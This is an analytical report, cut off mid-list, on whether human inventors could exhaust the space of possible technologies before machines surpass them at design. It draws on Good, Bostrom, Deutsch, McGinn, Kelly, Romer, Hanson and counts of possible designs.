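# Could people exhaust the space of possible technologies before machines out-design them?

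## The question and its terms

This report asks whether human inventors could find everything worth building before artificial systems become better designers than people. This combines two older questions, whether technology has an end, a point at which the laws of nature leave nothing useful to discover, and whether, and when, machines will out-design the people who built them. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have written at length about each, but very few have asked which would come first, so nearly all the evidence comes from work done for other purposes.

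### What it would mean to have found every engine

Engines are a convenient case because people have tried to list them all. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky (1948) described what he called the morphological method in his Halley lecture at Oxford. It aimed to give engineers "a schematic perspective over all of the possible solutions" to a large problem before they chose where to work. He reported that wartime researchers had applied it to jet engines and had enough money to build what they found, but he conceded that nobody has the time or means to carry out every solution in detail.

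A US National Research Council committee later did something similar for aircraft in *Propulsion Taxonomy*, an appendix to *Securing the Future of U.S. Air Transportation* (2003). It started from ten ways of getting useful output from fuel. Nine are heat cycles, in which a gas takes in heat at constant temperature, volume or pressure and gives it up in one of the same three ways. The tenth is the fuel cell, which turns fuel directly into electricity. Each could run continuously or in pulses, which makes 20 families. The committee struck out eight as physically impossible, because a steady flow would have to move against the pressure. Three ways of pressurising the gas turned the remaining 12 into 36, and five ways of releasing energy from the fuel turned 36 into 180. Leaving out the three that release energy too thinly for anything but niche uses reduced this to 72. Pairing these with eight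 propulsion mechanisms, from the propeller to the rocket, gave only 204 combinations, because most of the mechanisms suit either continuous or pulsed running, but not both. The committee thought that "only a very few" of these deserved more than passing attention.

A list of only 204 entries is not enough to conclude that engine design is nearly finished. Each entry is a family, so one entry covers every turbofan that anyone has built or could build on the same cycle, whatever its blades and alloys, and listing a family is far from building a working engine. The total also depends on what the committee left out. It excluded nuclear power because shielding is heavy, antimatter because it is hard to store, and batteries because they still needed a great deal of development. By the committee's estimate, the list would have almost doubled without one simplifying assumption, that the gas exchanges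 no heat during compression or expansion.

### Artefacts, design space and finding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* sets out the standard philosophical definition, in which an artefact is something made intentionally, by modifying materials, for a purpose. Wood shavings don't qualify because no one makes them intentionally, a stick thrown for a dog because no one has modified it, and an idly torn sheet of paper because the tearing has no purpose. Software may qualify, although most people would not ordinarily call a program an artefact. A shell from the beach used as a paperweight may or may not count, and it is hard to say whether washing it would be enough to make it an artefact.

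Here, an artefact is anything that someone or something makes to serve a purpose, including machines, materials, software and processes. This definition is looser than the philosophers' in that it includes designs that a computer produces, whether or not anyone would credit the computer with intentions. Borderline cases such as paperweights do not affect anyone's view about the end of invention, but they make any exact count of artefacts depend on what someone decides to include.

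The *design space* is the set of all artefacts that physical law and the available materials allow, built or not. It includes artefacts that no person has thought of or ever could.

We also need to define what it means to *find* something in this space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, distinguishes a farmer's tractor, which is physical capital, from the transmissible information needed to produce tractors, which is the technology. On that view, a design is found once somebody has the information to make it, even if nobody does. Knowing that a thing is possible is not enough. Bostrom discusses what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses computer simulation and derivation from known physical laws to study systems that nobody can yet build. Such work can show that a capability lies within the design space without showing how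 to achieve it.

### Three senses of "exhaust"

Exhausting the design space could mean finding every possible design, every important capability, or every design worth its cost.

Finding every design is by far the most demanding sense of exhausting the space. Two turbofans that differ by one degree in the angle of a blade are different designs, and people would have to know how to make both, though there seems to be little reason to want this.

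A capability, by contrast, is something that an artefact lets its user do, such as carry several hundred passengers across an ocean. Many designs can provide the same capability. Engine builders would have found every important capability once no possible engine could do anything important that existing engines cannot. *Physical limits*, the ceilings that the laws of nature set on performance, matter most here. For example, no heat engine running between two given temperatures can be more efficient than an ideal Carnot engine. Once an engine is close to that limit, new designs can improve its efficiency only a little, however many remain untried.

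Inventors who care about returns would stop earlier still, at the *economic limit*, the point past which further inventions are possible but not worth their cost. The physicist Jonathan Huebner makes the same distinction between physical and economic limits in his work on rates of invention. The economic limit is closest in meaning to "everything worth building", and it seems to be what the 2003 committee had in mind when it dismissed most of its 204 options.

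Finding every design would exhaust the space in the other two senses as well, but either of those can be met without the other. Inventors could run out of worthwhile designs while some possible and important capabilities remain undeveloped, because developing them would cost more than anyone would pay. They could also have every important capability but not yet have discovered cheaper ways of supplying them.

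In the economic sense, the boundary also moves, because an invention in one field can reopen another that looked finished when judged by cost. The committee thought that capturing and reusing heat inside a jet engine was impractical, because heat exchangers work only at surfaces and are therefore heavy. A way of exchanging heat throughout a volume of gas would change that conclusion, and superconducting motors would do the same for fuel cells.

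### Which finds belong to people

Engineers already use computers to search for designs, so a definition of "human ingenuity" must specify how much computer help it allows. The question would be trivial if any use of a computer disqualified an invention, because human invention would then have ended in many fields decades ago. It would be just as trivial if every result a person requested counted as human, because machines could then never out-design people.

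A workable definition lies between these. A discovery is human when people choose the problem and devise the method, and the computer only carries it out. If an engineer writes down the equations of airflow, chooses ten thousand blade shapes to try and has a computer test them, the discovery of the best blade is hers. If she instead trains a system on past designs and it learns its own way of proposing new ones, the discovery is the machine's, because she chose the problem but did not devise the procedure that produced the blade. Some cases will be hard to classify because people devise part of the method and a system learns the rest.

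The statistician I. J. Good divided the labour in much the same way. In a remark reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he says that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and humans in imagination. The usage above does not settle how long that will stay true.

Machines *surpass* people when they design better than the best human teams across nearly all fields. A program that designs better antennas than any engineer does not meet this definition if antennas are all it does better. A program that outperforms a typical engineer in every field may also fall short, because the best teams may still design better than it does.

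### Good's last invention

I. J. Good gave the best-known argument that machines will out-design people before people exhaust the space of possible technologies. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) considers a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good calls this process an "intelligence explosion" and says it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

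Good's word "need" means that people will no longer have to invent, not that they will stop. His argument assumes that much remains to be invented, because an intelligence explosion is possible only if the design space holds better machines than the first ultraintelligent one, and probably many of them. Good expected later machines to work on principles that he declined to guess at. If people had already found nearly everything worth finding by the time the first ultraintelligent machine appeared, it would have little left to invent.

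Good's argument depends less on how many possible technologies remain than on how hard they are to reach. Bostrom notes that the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each further step may demand more intelligence and more labour than the one before. An intelligence explosion would then continue only if intelligence grew faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Good doesn't estimate either rate. He forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, which was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

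The *human-first claim* reverses Good's order: people exhaust the design space before machines surpass them. Taken literally, this is problematic because a machine that out-designs people is itself an artefact. If physical law allows such a machine, it is in the design space, so people who had found every design, or every important capability, would have found it too. For the claim to hold, they would have to find it last, or find it and not build it. The claim is more interesting and easier to test if it is limited to the rest of the space, such as engines, drugs, materials and ordinary software.

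### The technological completion conjecture

The nearest thing in philosophy to a claim that invention could be completed is Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*. Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", the world will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. In later work he uses *technological maturity* for roughly the resulting state, in which nearly all the important capabilities that technology could give have been obtained.

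He pictures the space of obtainable capabilities as a large but finite box, and research effort as sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines which parts fill first, but with enough sand the whole box fills. People eventually gain the capability a neglected technology would have provided, either by another route or because general progress in instruments and understanding has made the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort.

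Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false:

- Some capability might depend on a technology that is physically possible but so difficult to develop that it would stay out of reach even after an indefinitely long effort.
- Some important capability might depend on a single technology that people could have developed but never do, even though research carries on elsewhere.

He adds that someone could accept the conjecture and deny its condition, holding that research will effectively stop before the box is full.

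His conjecture covers only capabilities that are both important and basic, so it fits the capability sense of "exhaust" and falls well short of a claim about every design. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, restates it as covering all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which is a much stronger claim and harder to believe. It also matters that the box is finite, because with an endless supply of important capabilities, research could eventually reach any given one and still never finish.

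The conjecture leaves out who will obtain the capabilities and when, the two things that matter most for the human-first claim. Bostrom writes that the capabilities "will be obtained", and machines could obtain all or most of them. He evidently thinks this is a live possibility, since in the same essay he repeats Good's idea that superintelligent machines may be the last invention people need to make. He also gives no date. When he asks whether a difficult technology will really never arrive, he offers horizons from 50 to 10,000 years, and his argument against a permanent plateau in technology also sets timescales aside. So a reader could accept the conjecture entirely and still think that people will contribute only a small early share of what there is to find.

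### Four conditions

The human-first claim therefore requires much more than the completion conjecture. All four of the following conditions must hold at once, under whichever sense of "exhaust" the claim's defender chooses.

1. The design space is bounded, in the sense that there is a finite stock of things to find. The evidence here consists of counts of possible designs, some of which run to many orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and of calculations of physical limits.
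2. The space lies within human reach, so that no important part of it is too complex or too strange for people to design. Philosophical arguments about what human minds can grasp bear on this, along with the few small spaces that people have searched to the end.
3. Human search is fast enough to finish in the time available. Economists and historians supply the evidence, from records of invention, from models of growth and from estimates of research productivity, which is the growth or improvement that a unit of research effort yields.
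4. Machines surpass people only after that search is over. Comparisons of people and machines at work on the same design problems bear most directly on this, and the record of past judgments about technology's limits gives some idea of how far to trust anyone's forecast of the date.

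## Philosophical arguments about what people can design

The claim that people could exhaust the space of possible technologies before machines out-design them raises two philosophical questions. The first is whether people could find the design for a machine that out-designs them last, or find it earlier and not build it. The claim, taken literally, requires one or the other, because such a machine is itself a possible technology. The second is whether human minds could find every other possible technology, even with unlimited time.

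### The surpassing machine is part of the space

Good wrote about what would follow an ultraintelligent machine and did not address what people must find before it. Nobody seems to have published the argument below, which is an inference from the definitions of "artefact", "design space" and "exhaust".

1. A machine that surpasses people would be an artefact, so if it is possible, the design space contains it.
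2. People have not exhausted the space until they have found this machine.
3. Once they build it, machines have surpassed people.
4. If the machine is possible, then, people can exhaust the space first only by finding the machine after everything else, or by finding it earlier and not building it until they have found the rest.

Step 2 holds if exhausting the space means finding every design. It also holds if it means finding every important capability, since the ability to out-design every human team would help people obtain many others. It is less secure if people need only find what is worth its cost, because the machine might be possible but too expensive. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, gives a reason to expect this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He thinks that a very humanlike mind would need very humanlike tissue, and that the closer the tissue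 came to a real brain, the more sense it would make to have a child instead. But a machine can design well without thinking as people do, and Kelly expects artificial minds to be useful mainly because they will think differently.

The argument also assumes that people find the machine themselves. A weaker machine that does not yet surpass people might find it instead. That would not support the human-first claim, because people would have missed one of the most important technologies in the space.

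### Denying, forgoing or excluding the machine

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, gives the best-known argument against the simplest answer, which is that a machine that out-designs people is impossible. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of reader's notes, reproduces passages from his 2011 book in which he answers the philosopher John Searle. Searle had pointed out that people once likened the brain to gears, hydraulic pipes and steam engines, and he saw no more reason to take the comparison with computers literally. Deutsch replies that a steam engine cannot simulate other physical systems, whereas a universal computer can, so it must be able to do whatever neurons do. In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, he writes that he and most researchers in his field doubt that the brain owes its abilities to quantum computation.

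This argument supports the possibility of a machine that designs as well as people, but not better. Machines might still out-design people through speed and numbers. Bostrom describes *uploading*, in which engineers would scan a brain in detail and run the result as software. Copying an upload might take minutes, and the copies might think thousands or millions of times as fast as a brain. A large team of fast copies of the best engineers would presumably out-design the engineers themselves, even if no copy ever had an idea that its original could not have had.

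Kelly objects that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time. With real limits on both, the hardware matters a lot, so Deutsch's argument doesn't show that anyone could build a practical machine that outpaces a brain. Kelly also asks why human intelligence might not already be at the maximum. He has no evidence that it is, and he says himself that calculators and search engines already exceed people in arithmetic and memory, which counts against the idea.

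Another way out is for people to learn how to build the machine and then choose not to, which would still count as finding it. But it is hard to see how they could be sure the design worked without running it. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Patel's podcast, Patel asked about problems said to be insoluble, and Deutsch remarked that nobody can prove a simulated brain possible without making one or having a design they can prove will work. Engineers can often calculate how an engine will perform before they build it, but calculation seems unlikely to replace a trial for a machine whose whole merit is having ideas no human team would have.

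People would also have to keep to their decision. Bostrom lists four difficulties for anyone who thinks that humanity might permanently give up technological development:

- Enough people must become unwilling to continue, against what looks like an inexorable process of research.
- The decision must bind every country and every underground movement.
- It must survive for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
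- Whatever brings all this about, such as worldwide surveillance or mind control, must not itself transform the human condition.

A ban on one kind of machine would be narrower than this, and it would need to last only until people had found every other technology. In one respect it would be harder to keep, because all other research would continue. Bostrom expects general progress to make neglected technologies easy to develop. If he is right, it would also make the banned machine easy to develop, so the ban would become harder to enforce as people came closer to finishing.

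Limiting the human-first claim to artefacts other than the machine removes the contradiction, and leaves the question of whether people would find all the others before anyone built the machine. Many of the machine's likely components, such as fast processors, learning algorithms and brain scanners, have uses of their own and would still be among the artefacts people had to find. For the claim to hold, people would have to find all of these components without combining them into the machine until they had found everything else.

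### If the machine came last

People could still invent the surpassing machine after everything else. Suppose there are 1,000 important inventions, including that machine, and people make them in random order. The chance that the machine comes last is 1 in 1,000, and on average people would have made only half of the other inventions before it.

The odds improve if "exhaust" means finding nearly everything. If the machine only has to be among the last 5 per cent of inventions, the chance is 1 in 20, whether there are 1,000 inventions or a million. But the odds worsen again if there is more than one way to build such a machine. If uploading and writing a program from scratch would both work, and they count as two of the 1,000 inventions, the chance that they are the last two is 1 in 499,500, and the chance that both fall in the last 5 per cent is about 1 in 400.

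The order of invention is not random, because easy improvements tend to come before hard ones, many inventions depend on earlier ones, and people put more effort into what they expect to be worthwhile. For the human-first claim to be likely, these influences would have to make a machine that out-designs people one of the last inventions, so it would have to be among the hardest of all possible technologies to develop.

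One reason to think that building machines that out-design people is hard is that Good's forecast failed. Deutsch also expected *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine capable of every kind of thinking that people do, to be hard to build. The summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, describes AGI as inevitable but very hard, with no sign at that time that it was imminent.

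However, people could make a very hard invention well before they run out of things to invent. Bostrom points out that a good enough brain scan could make up for a poor understanding of how the brain works, so engineers might be able to create an upload largely by brute force. Other inventions may have no such shortcut. Kelly argues that curing cancer or prolonging life will take a great many experiments, however clever the experimenters are. Some of those results could easily arrive after a machine that out-designs people. As the easy inventions ran out, the rest would also cost more to find and a machine that could find them would be worth more, so people would have a growing reason to work on the machine while much of the space was still unexplored.

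Nobody knows how to rank undiscovered inventions by difficulty, so these arguments don't rule out that a machine able to out-design people would be the last thing people invent. But anyone who claims it would be last needs a better reason than that it is hard to build.

### Deutsch on unlimited reach

David Deutsch believes that people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* reproduces passages in which he says that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". He thinks people can create that knowledge, and that they survive by using it to solve problems as they arise. He expects new problems to keep arising, but doesn't consider any of them a permanent barrier.

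This assumes that no important knowledge is beyond human minds. In the interview with Patel, Deutsch argues that the brain is a universal computer, so apart from limits on speed and memory it can run any program that any other computer can. He says people can also overcome those limits, because if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Even if some concepts required special hardware that human brains lack, he argues, that hardware would be connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. He concludes that people and AGIs have the same range.

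Deutsch's view nevertheless conflicts with the human-first claim. According to The Marginalian's (2011) review of the book, his central question is whether progress must end in catastrophe or completion, or is unbounded, and he answers that it is unbounded. On his view, people will always be near the beginning, so neither they nor machines will ever exhaust the space.

He also makes it harder to say when machines would have surpassed people. An engineer who extended her brain with the fastest available processors could keep up with the machines, but only by becoming partly artificial. It is unclear whether her discoveries would then count as human.

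Patel pressed Deutsch on whether progress could be endless if people can only ever reach a finite amount of matter, which would limit their computation. Deutsch answered that theories of cosmology change about once a decade, that he guesses there is no such limit, and that his outlook doesn't depend on it, since people would still choose what to do with whatever they had. That may be true of his outlook, but the claim that people could exhaust the space of possible technologies before machines out-design them does depend on it. If matter and computation are finite, so is the number of designs anyone could ever specify, although it may be enormous.

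Patel also doubted that all people are capable of understanding the same things. He cited a survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch attributed the difference to culture and motivation rather than hardware, except in cases of brain damage, and compared it to not learning Mandarin because you don't want to speak it enough. Patel answered that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores, and Deutsch suggested that some factor nobody had controlled for might explain this. If Patel is right that brains differ in what they can grasp, there may well be things that no human brain can grasp unaided.

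In a LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one commenter rejects Deutsch's distinction between limits of quantity and limits of kind. The commenter points out that only a computer with infinite memory is truly universal, and that a finite memory restricts which theories a mind can consider. Deutsch accepts part of this. He says people could not solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) within the age of the universe.

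Deutsch treats such limits as secondary because he is interested in what people can do in principle. But they are central to the human-first claim, which requires people to finish before machines surpass them. People could be capable of designing every possible technology and still need a million years to do it.

### Questions closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), thinks there are true theories that people can never understand. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and people understand electrons, which monkeys presumably do not. McGinn sees no reason to suppose that human minds are the first that can grasp everything.

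McGinn illustrates this with a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind could notice that the physical world needed explaining, but it could never arrive at the idea of an atom. People may be in the same position about consciousness. McGinn is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he doubts that anyone can grasp that property. People can observe their conscious states by looking inward, but they can't observe how those states depend on the brain. A complete theory would also have to explain what echolocation is like for a bat, and people seem unable to form that concept because they have no such experience. He concedes that the long failure to solve the problem suggests that people can't solve it, but is far from conclusive.

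Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, that does not obviously put any useful artefact out of reach. To surpass people, a machine only has to produce better designs, and Bostrom notes that uploads would have the same practical effects whether or not they were conscious. People can also make things they don't understand. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier remarks in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that craft-based cultures can invent plenty of useful technologies.

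The astronomer Martin Rees has a broader concern, closer to Huebner's suggestion that the human brain itself limits invention. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, he says that people may be as unaware of some concepts crucial to understanding physical reality as a monkey is of Darwinism. He expects people to reach this limit first when they try to understand very complex systems, such as the brain. If he is right, whole families of artefacts could depend on ideas that people will never have. But he raises such concepts only as a possibility, and it is hard to see what evidence could show which ones are missing.

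Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply in *The end of science?* that such arguments confuse having an accurate theory with finding it intuitive. Mathematicians can work out how many edges and faces a four-dimensional cube has, although they may not be able to picture one. Physicists can't easily picture curved spacetime either, yet satellite navigation relies on their theory of it. For invention, a theory's accuracy usually matters more than whether people find it intuitive.

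Boudry and colleagues also object to judging human limits by a single unaided brain, because writing, mathematics, computers and other people all extend what a person can think about. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community as a whole does. They therefore think science is unlikely ever to come to a sudden halt, and more likely to slow gradually as each advance takes more resources. They challenge their opponents to show that no possible combination of aids would bring people closer to solving a supposed mystery. That is a lot to ask, because nobody can list the aids that people might one day invent. The lack of such a proof is a good reason not to declare a mystery unsolvable, but it doesn't show that people can solve every mystery.

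The human-first claim is further complicated because some of these aids are machines. A discovery still belongs to people if they made it using a climate model whose equations they wrote, but not if it came from a system that learns its own way of designing and perhaps produces designs that people struggle to interpret. People do less of the search themselves as they have to rely more on such systems to reach the hardest parts of the space.

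Machines may also have limits on what they can design. According to Boudry and colleagues, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that any finite thinking system, evolved or not, has a structure that restricts what it can represent. If people and machines had different limits, machines could surpass people in nearly all fields and still miss a few designs that only people would find.

### Complexity and delay

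An artefact might also be out of reach because it is too complicated, even if people understand all the principles behind it. According to Bostrom, Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that attempts to make complex systems safer often backfire, because each safety mechanism adds complexity and gives parts more ways to interact unexpectedly. Bostrom's example is that hiring more guards for a site raises the risk that attackers will recruit one of them.

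Lanier argued in 2000 that software had a similar problem. Processors were doubling in speed about every year and a half, but programmers were not getting much better at writing programs. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster, but it had to run overnight to do the same job.

Lanier gave several causes. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work, his disks had grown faster than the connections to them, and large programs accumulate old code that fits badly with the new. He also thought software was brittle, because a small error tends to break it. He asked whether these problems were due to human error or intrinsic to software, and claimed only "metaphorical support" for the second answer. He thought biological evolution had the same difficulty. Germs quickly become resistant to drugs but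 would take a very long time to evolve into owls, and in every example he knew, the parts of a system that can change fast cannot change very much.

His evidence comes from the software of 25 years ago, and he allowed that unforeseen intellectual achievements might overcome the problem. He also thought that some of the bad habits behind it might arise even if people didn't write the code. Such a barrier would therefore support the human-first claim by delaying the machines that might surpass people, but it would also weaken the claim by putting complex artefacts beyond the people trying to finish the search.

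Bostrom doubts that complexity or any other difficulty would permanently halt technology not far above its present level. Physical law doesn't seem to require such a halt, and he considers a lasting decision to stop unlikely for the reasons given above. If the next level is hard only because it takes a great many feasible steps, humanity will get there eventually. Difficulty creates a ceiling only if the work can't be divided into such steps. An example would be an enormously complex system that fails if any part is wrong, and that nobody could develop by trial and error or assemble from parts tested separately. Even then, the barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other route to a radically different human condition, which he finds improbable.

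This is a good argument against a permanent plateau, but it supports the human-first claim less than it seems to. Bostrom needs only one route to stay open, whereas the human-first claim requires every important part of the space to be open to people. A single valuable capability that depended on an indivisible, error-intolerant system would refute that claim without affecting his argument. His argument also allows for a delay long enough for machines to surpass people before the search was over.

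### Whether "surpass" has a clear meaning

Kelly argues instead that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has no single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet few would call squirrels smarter than people. He regards each mind as a bundle of different abilities and expects engineers to face trade-offs among them, so a machine built to do everything would do each thing less well than a specialised one. He predicts that artificial minds will exceed people in many respects, but that no single one will be better at everything people do.

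If he is right, there may never be a moment when machines become more intelligent than people. But the human-first claim doesn't depend on such a moment, because it is about designs, which people can compare task by task. Engineers can check whether a wing designed by a machine is lighter than the best human-designed wing of the same strength, or whether a machine's program gives the same answers in less time than the best human one, without deciding whether the machine is intelligent or in what way.

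Machines could surpass people at design with a different system ahead in each field. Kelly observes that machines as a class can outdo any person at running, lifting and precise cutting, although no one machine beats an average person at everything. He chose his examples of superhuman machines, a calculator and a search engine, before there were AI systems that could write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Such systems make his prediction about specialisation less certain, although they do not show that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

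Comparing tasks still leaves some difficulties. One wing may be lighter and another cheaper to repair, so somebody has to decide how much each quality matters before calling either design better. What counts as "nearly all fields" also depends on how finely people divide engineering into fields. These choices could shift by some years the date at which machines surpass people, and people could dispute that date for even longer. The choices would matter much less if machines' designs were better in every respect that engineers cared about.

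This reply does not refute Kelly's point about experiments. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, and says that no machine could work out in a day how to build a fusion reactor by thinking about past experiments. A machine with better ideas would still have to wait for cells to grow and reactors to run. Where experiments take most of the time, machines might therefore take longer to overtake people than their intelligence would suggest, but people would have to wait for the same experiments before they could finish the search.

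## Counting possible designs, and small spaces searched to the end

Even if no design is beyond human minds, people would still have to search through all of them, and the number of possible designs grows much faster than the number of ingredients. The economist Paul Romer illustrated this with a child's chemistry set. A mixture either contains a given ingredient or doesn't, so each extra ingredient doubles the number of possible mixtures. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 mixtures, 20 allow about a million, and 100 allow 2^100, or about 10^30. Ten billion people each testing one mixture every second would need about 4 trillion years to test them all, nearly 300 times the age of the universe.

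*Recipes and Economic Growth*, a paper on growth models, credits Romer with the stronger claim that a chemistry set allows more combinations than the universe has atoms. The usual estimate is about 10^80 atoms, so for a set of 100 ingredients the claim is true only if people can also vary the amounts. Ten possible amounts of each ingredient would give 10^100 mixtures.

In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, Romer works through a smaller case, mixing four of about 100 chemical elements in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10, with the smallest number always 1. He gets 330 billion recipes and says that laboratories testing a thousand a day would need nearly a million years. But he counts every recipe 24 times, because he treats copper, tin, zinc and iron as a different choice from tin, copper, zinc and iron. The correct total is about 13.5 billion, which would take about 37,000 years at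 that rate, or 37 years at a million tests a day. People could therefore finish searching this space. Romer points out that he has left out mixtures of more than four elements, fractional proportions, and differences in temperature and pressure, and these would soon make the space too large to finish.

### Finite, but far too large

The number of possible artefacts is still finite if their size and energy are limited, even though a turbine blade could apparently sit at infinitely many angles. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein used the physics of black holes to derive a limit on the information that a region of space can hold. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. E includes the energy of the mass itself, mc². For one kilogram of matter in a sphere one metre in radius, the limit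 is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits. Two artefacts that differ physically must differ in at least one bit, so there can be at most 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10^43 artefacts of that size and mass.

The Bekenstein bound therefore shows that the design space is bounded for artefacts up to any chosen size, which is the first condition of the human-first claim. But it doesn't help anyone search that space. The number above has about 8 × 10^42 digits, and nearly everything it counts is useless hot gas or rubble.

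Kauffman and Roli (2021) give a more familiar example in *The World Is Not a Theorem*. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acids, so there are 20^200, or about 10^260, possible proteins 200 amino acids long. They imagine each of the 10^80 particles in the universe making one of these proteins every 10^-43 seconds. They say making each protein once would take 10^37 times the age of the universe, but their figures imply about 10^120 times.

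Neither people nor machines could exhaust a space of this size by trying every design, or even by listing them all. A short program could in principle print every sequence of 200 amino acids, and a laboratory could make a great many of them to order, but nobody would know what most of them did. Kauffman and Roli mention Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible 410-page book. Such a library would include an excellent manual for every engine, along with countless copies that each contained one disastrous misprint, and a reader could not tell the good manual from the flawed copies. An artefact serves a purpose, so finding one requires knowing what it is good for. The human-first claim is therefore false if "exhaust" means finding every design.

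### What the count leaves out

The claim could still be true if people only have to find every important capability, or every design worth its cost. Most combinations are irrelevant to both goals. About 96 per cent of the 10^30 mixtures from the chemistry set contain between 40 and 60 ingredients, and there is little reason to expect mixtures of that many ingredients to be useful. Only about 4 million mixtures contain four ingredients or fewer, and a laboratory testing a thousand a day would finish those in about 11 years. About 19 trillion contain ten or fewer, and ten is roughly the number of elements in the alloys used for jet engine turbine blades. The ten billion testers would finish these in about half an hour.

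The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* makes a similar point about ideas, giving "chicken ice cream" as an example of a bad combination. It starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1 per cent of the pairs are viable. Rounding down, that gives 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas, and so on. The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model on this kind of recombination. The essay's result depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent. If only one pair in a million were viable, the first round would probably produce nothing and the process would stop.

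Many useful designs also do the same job as others. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in both horses and people, although the two versions differ at dozens of places in their amino acid chains. Someone looking for a protein to carry oxygen would need to find only one of the many variants that work.

Theory can also rule out whole regions of the space at once. Conservation of energy excludes every perpetual motion machine, whatever its design. The 2003 engine committee removed eight of its 20 families on physical grounds, without building anything.

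Romer knows that most combinations are worthless, but he thinks a great many valuable ones remain. His evidence is the milk cow, which he describes as a small mobile factory that finds its own raw materials, repairs itself and builds its own replacement. Evolution produced the cow by trial and error along a single path, so he infers there must be an unimaginably large number of other valuable structures. In an interview reproduced by Solman (2010), in *A Few More Thoughts on 'Rational Optimism'*, he says people will not run out of important discoveries before the sun destroys the solar system in 5 or 10 billion years.

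The cow proves that the space contains at least one remarkable structure that nobody would have thought to look for. It is much weaker evidence of how common such structures are, particularly since all known living things are related and so come from one small part of the space. To say how much is left to find, Romer would need to know what share of untried combinations is valuable and how much better the valuable ones are than what people already have.

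### Hanson and Caplan on a million years

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the value of new discoveries will run out even though the combinations won't. His colleague Bryan Caplan reported in a post on Econlib (2010) that Hanson had repeatedly told him people would discover all useful science and technology within the next million years, because there is only so much to know. Caplan asked whether Hanson would say the same about art. One possible reply is that only science can be complete, because science is about truth and art is about creativity. Caplan questioned whether "useful" is more like "true" or more like "interesting". He thought people might keep inventing new applications for science forever, even if science itself stood still.

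Hanson accepted the comparison with art, but clarified that he expected people to keep discovering valuable things, such as new stories and theorems, because the space of combinations is far too large to exhaust. Each discovery would have close substitutes among billions of earlier ones, however, so innovation would add almost nothing to economic growth compared with what it adds today. The latest million discoveries would be worth no more to people than the previous million had been to their ancestors. He limited this claim to "creatures like us", since he thinks there is a limit to how much value such creatures can get from anything. Somebody might create beings that gained more and more value from increasingly rare discoveries, but Hanson doubted that such beings would evolve in a competitive world.

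This is close to the economic sense of "exhaust", and it has the advantage that the design space doesn't need to be small. But Hanson and Caplan were arguing about what people value, and neither offered measurements. Hanson's argument is also more convincing for novels than for medicine. A reader who can't get one good novel can choose another, but a patient with an otherwise incurable disease has no substitute for the drug that would cure it. Hanson could reply that there are only so many diseases, but that would be a claim about how many important problems exist, which is harder to defend than a claim about taste. One commenter on Caplan's post added that even after people knew all the science, they would still have to do the engineering, which is partly an art.

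Like Bostrom, Hanson leaves open whether people or machines would make the discoveries. He could be right about the million years even if machines surpassed people in the first thousand.

### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman, the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist Johannes Jaeger elaborate on Caplan's point about endless applications, using the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an *affordance*, roughly a use an object has for some creature. Kauffman and Roli ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. An engine block can drive a tractor, but it can also crack coconuts or hold bottles of wine.

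The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The number of uses is indefinite. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265, and nobody knows what uses the next thousand years will bring.
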